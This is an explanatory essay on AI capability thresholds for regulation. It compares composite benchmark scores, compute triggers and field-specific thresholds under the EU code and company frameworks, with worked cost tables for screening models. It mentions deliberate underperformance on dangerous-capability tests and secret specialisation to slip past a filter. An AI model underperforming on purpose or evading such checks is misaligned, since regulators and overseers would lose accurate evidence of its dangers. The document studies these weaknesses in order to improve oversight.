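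When a model's skills are uneven, benchmark scores similar to a reference model's don't show that it is equally safe if the benchmarks miss its strongest skill. Suppose Muse Spark were the reference for Claude Opus 4.6 and WMDP-Cyber were the only hacking test. Their nearly identical scores would make the two look equally safe, although Claude Opus 4.6 did far better on Cybench. The code of July 2025 does not specify which benchmarks are relevant. The copies hosted by the Future of Life Institute and Zacherl are worded differently and require tests of both general ability and the particular risk, but this requirement would not help if scores on the hacking test had reached their ceiling.

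Measurement error also makes the rule hard to apply. If two AI models were equally able and the errors on ten tests were independent, the new model would score no higher than the reference model on all ten only about once in a thousand comparisons. The rule therefore needs to allow slightly higher scores, but a large allowance can hide a real gain. A model that passes its own assessment can apparently serve as the reference for the next one, so small gains could also build up (five gains of two points each would add up to ten).

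The code's security rule is much looser. A developer is exempt from the code's measures against theft if its AI model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model. The exemption does not specify which capabilities to compare. If the Commission accepted a comparison of general ability, a model with a mediocre overall score but strong hacking abilities could go unprotected.

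### Anthropic's index as a warning of faster research

Anthropic uses its internal version of the ECI to watch for acceleration in AI research. If AI models did much of the work of building their successors, every ability could improve faster than developers could prepare for. Anthropic fits one line to its best scores from before a chosen date and another to its best scores from after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

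Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treats AI that greatly accelerates research as a danger separate from weapons. Earlier versions defined a dramatic acceleration as about two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, within one year. With Claude Mythos Preview, the index's pace more than doubled when measured from some starting dates, but Anthropic attributed this to human researchers and did not conclude that AI was driving the acceleration.

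A ratio can show that progress sped up, but not why. It also shares the index's weaknesses, such as having few benchmarks hard enough for the newest AI models. A single release can also mislead, as was clear when Claude Opus 4.7 returned to the old trend.

The signal also arrives late. If progress on the public ECI doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the leading AI model's score would take almost three months to rise 3.3 points above the old trend, which is about the margin of error for Claude Fable 5. An overall measure still suits this danger better than it suits hacking, because Anthropic is looking for a broad rise in ability. But if research sped up because models had become much better at one skill, such as running experiments, the overall score might show little of the speedup until the resulting models were finished.

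### Separate thresholds by field

For weapons and hacking, the largest developers have mostly set thresholds by field. Anthropic judges a model's help with chemical and biological weapons against two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, regardless of the model's overall capability score. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High in just one field needs safeguards for that field before release. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, among other risks.

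These levels are hard to compare across companies. Vanschoren (2025) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that the three developers have no common standards for their frameworks. A model could reach a threshold at one company and stay below the nearest equivalent at another.

Once an AI model is covered, the EU's code also requires its developer to define, for each risk, measurable levels based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. The EU therefore uses an overall measure to decide which developers have these duties, and separate measures to decide whether each risk is acceptable.

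Companies have similarly used an overall measure to decide when to run tests in specific fields, not to replace those tests. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods) more than doubled. Google DeepMind's, from 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase.

### Arguments for and against overall measures

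Overall measures are quick and inexpensive to run. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests that a benchmark for this purpose should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. By contrast, under the EU's code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks.

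A developer can also estimate compute before training starts. Compute is hard to dispute because nobody has to decide whether the tester used the right prompts or whether a refusal counts as a failure. However, the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a study of how hard it is to estimate compute for complex designs and to detect undeclared training.

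Composite scores have an advantage when developers want to avoid regulation. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that a company would damage its own reputation if it deliberately did badly on well-known benchmarks. A low score on a test of help with biological weapons wouldn't hurt its reputation, so a developer has more reason to underperform on that test.

The main objection to relying on an overall measure is that it may not include the dangerous skill. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a composite score for the EU, based on the first principal component of four benchmarks. The weights are 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.30 for the hardest level of MATH and 1.98 for HumanEval. Each benchmark result is a fraction from 0 to 1, and the composite score is the weighted sum of the results minus 5.25.

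The example threshold is 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A model with results of 66%, 45%, 50% and 85% on the four tests, in that order, scores 0.77. Raising its result on HumanEval, the programming test, to 98% would lift the score to 1.03, above the threshold. Improving at virology or hacking would not change the score unless it also raised one of the four results.

Hobbhahn and colleagues designed the composite to identify the most advanced AI models, but leave open whether it is suitable for identifying systemic risk. They also recommend updating the threshold every six months as the leading models improve. This follows the Act's definition, but it means that a model that can help make a weapon could drop out of the regulated group when better models appear, even though it is no less dangerous.

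### A filter or a substitute

A regulator can use a composite score to decide which AI models need tests in specific fields, or use it in place of those tests. Vanschoren recommends the first use. Every general-purpose model would take low-cost tests of general ability, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a minimum score would then take tests for particular dangers, as would any model intended for a high-risk field, whatever its score.

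An example shows what the choice costs. Suppose there are 1,000 AI models, and hacking becomes dangerous at one standard deviation above the mean, so that 159 models are dangerous. Scores follow a normal distribution, and the hacking test makes no mistakes. A needless test, meaning a full test of a harmless model, costs 1 unit, and a missed dangerous model costs 50. The results depend on the correlation between the composite and hacking ability:

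| AI models tested | Missed, correlation 0.9 | Needless tests | Cost | Missed, correlation 0.7 | Needless tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite at least 1 SD above the mean (159) | 43 | 43 | 2,193 | 75 | 75 | 3,825 |
| Composite at least 0.5 SD above the mean (309) | 9 | 159 | 609 | 37 | 187 | 2,037 |
| Composite above the mean (500) | 1 | 342 | 392 | 13 | 354 | 1,004 |
| All (1,000) | 0 | 841 | 841 | 0 | 841 | 841 |

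At a correlation of 0.9, testing every AI model with an above-average composite gives the lowest total loss in the table, but at 0.7, testing all the models gives a lower loss. The weight given to a miss matters as much as the correlation. If a miss counted as only 2 needless tests, the strictest filter would give the lowest loss at either correlation, but even 50 is a low weight for missing a model that could enable severe harm.

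A substitute and a filter with the same cut-off miss the same AI models, because neither tests models below it. A substitute restricts every model above the cut-off, whereas a filter sends those models for a hacking test. With a correlation of 0.9 and a cut-off one standard deviation above the mean, a substitute would restrict 43 harmless models that the test would have cleared. If each wrongful restriction is as burdensome as five tests, the lowest total burden among the three cut-offs is 1,245 units for a substitute and 392 for a filter. A filter can use a low cut-off because its false alarms lead only to a test.

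Deliberate specialisation weakens the case for a filter. Suppose developers secretly tune ten of the harmless models with below-average composite scores until they are dangerous at hacking. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the best filter in the table would miss all ten, and its cost would rise to 892, compared with 831 for testing every model.

A quick hacking test for the models the filter leaves out could recover much of the loss. In the original example of 1,000 models with a correlation of 0.7, the 500 with below-average composites could each get a quick test that costs 0.05 units. If the test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones for full testing, about three dangerous models still go undetected. The total cost is about 578 units, compared with 1,004 for the composite filter alone and 841 for full tests of every model.
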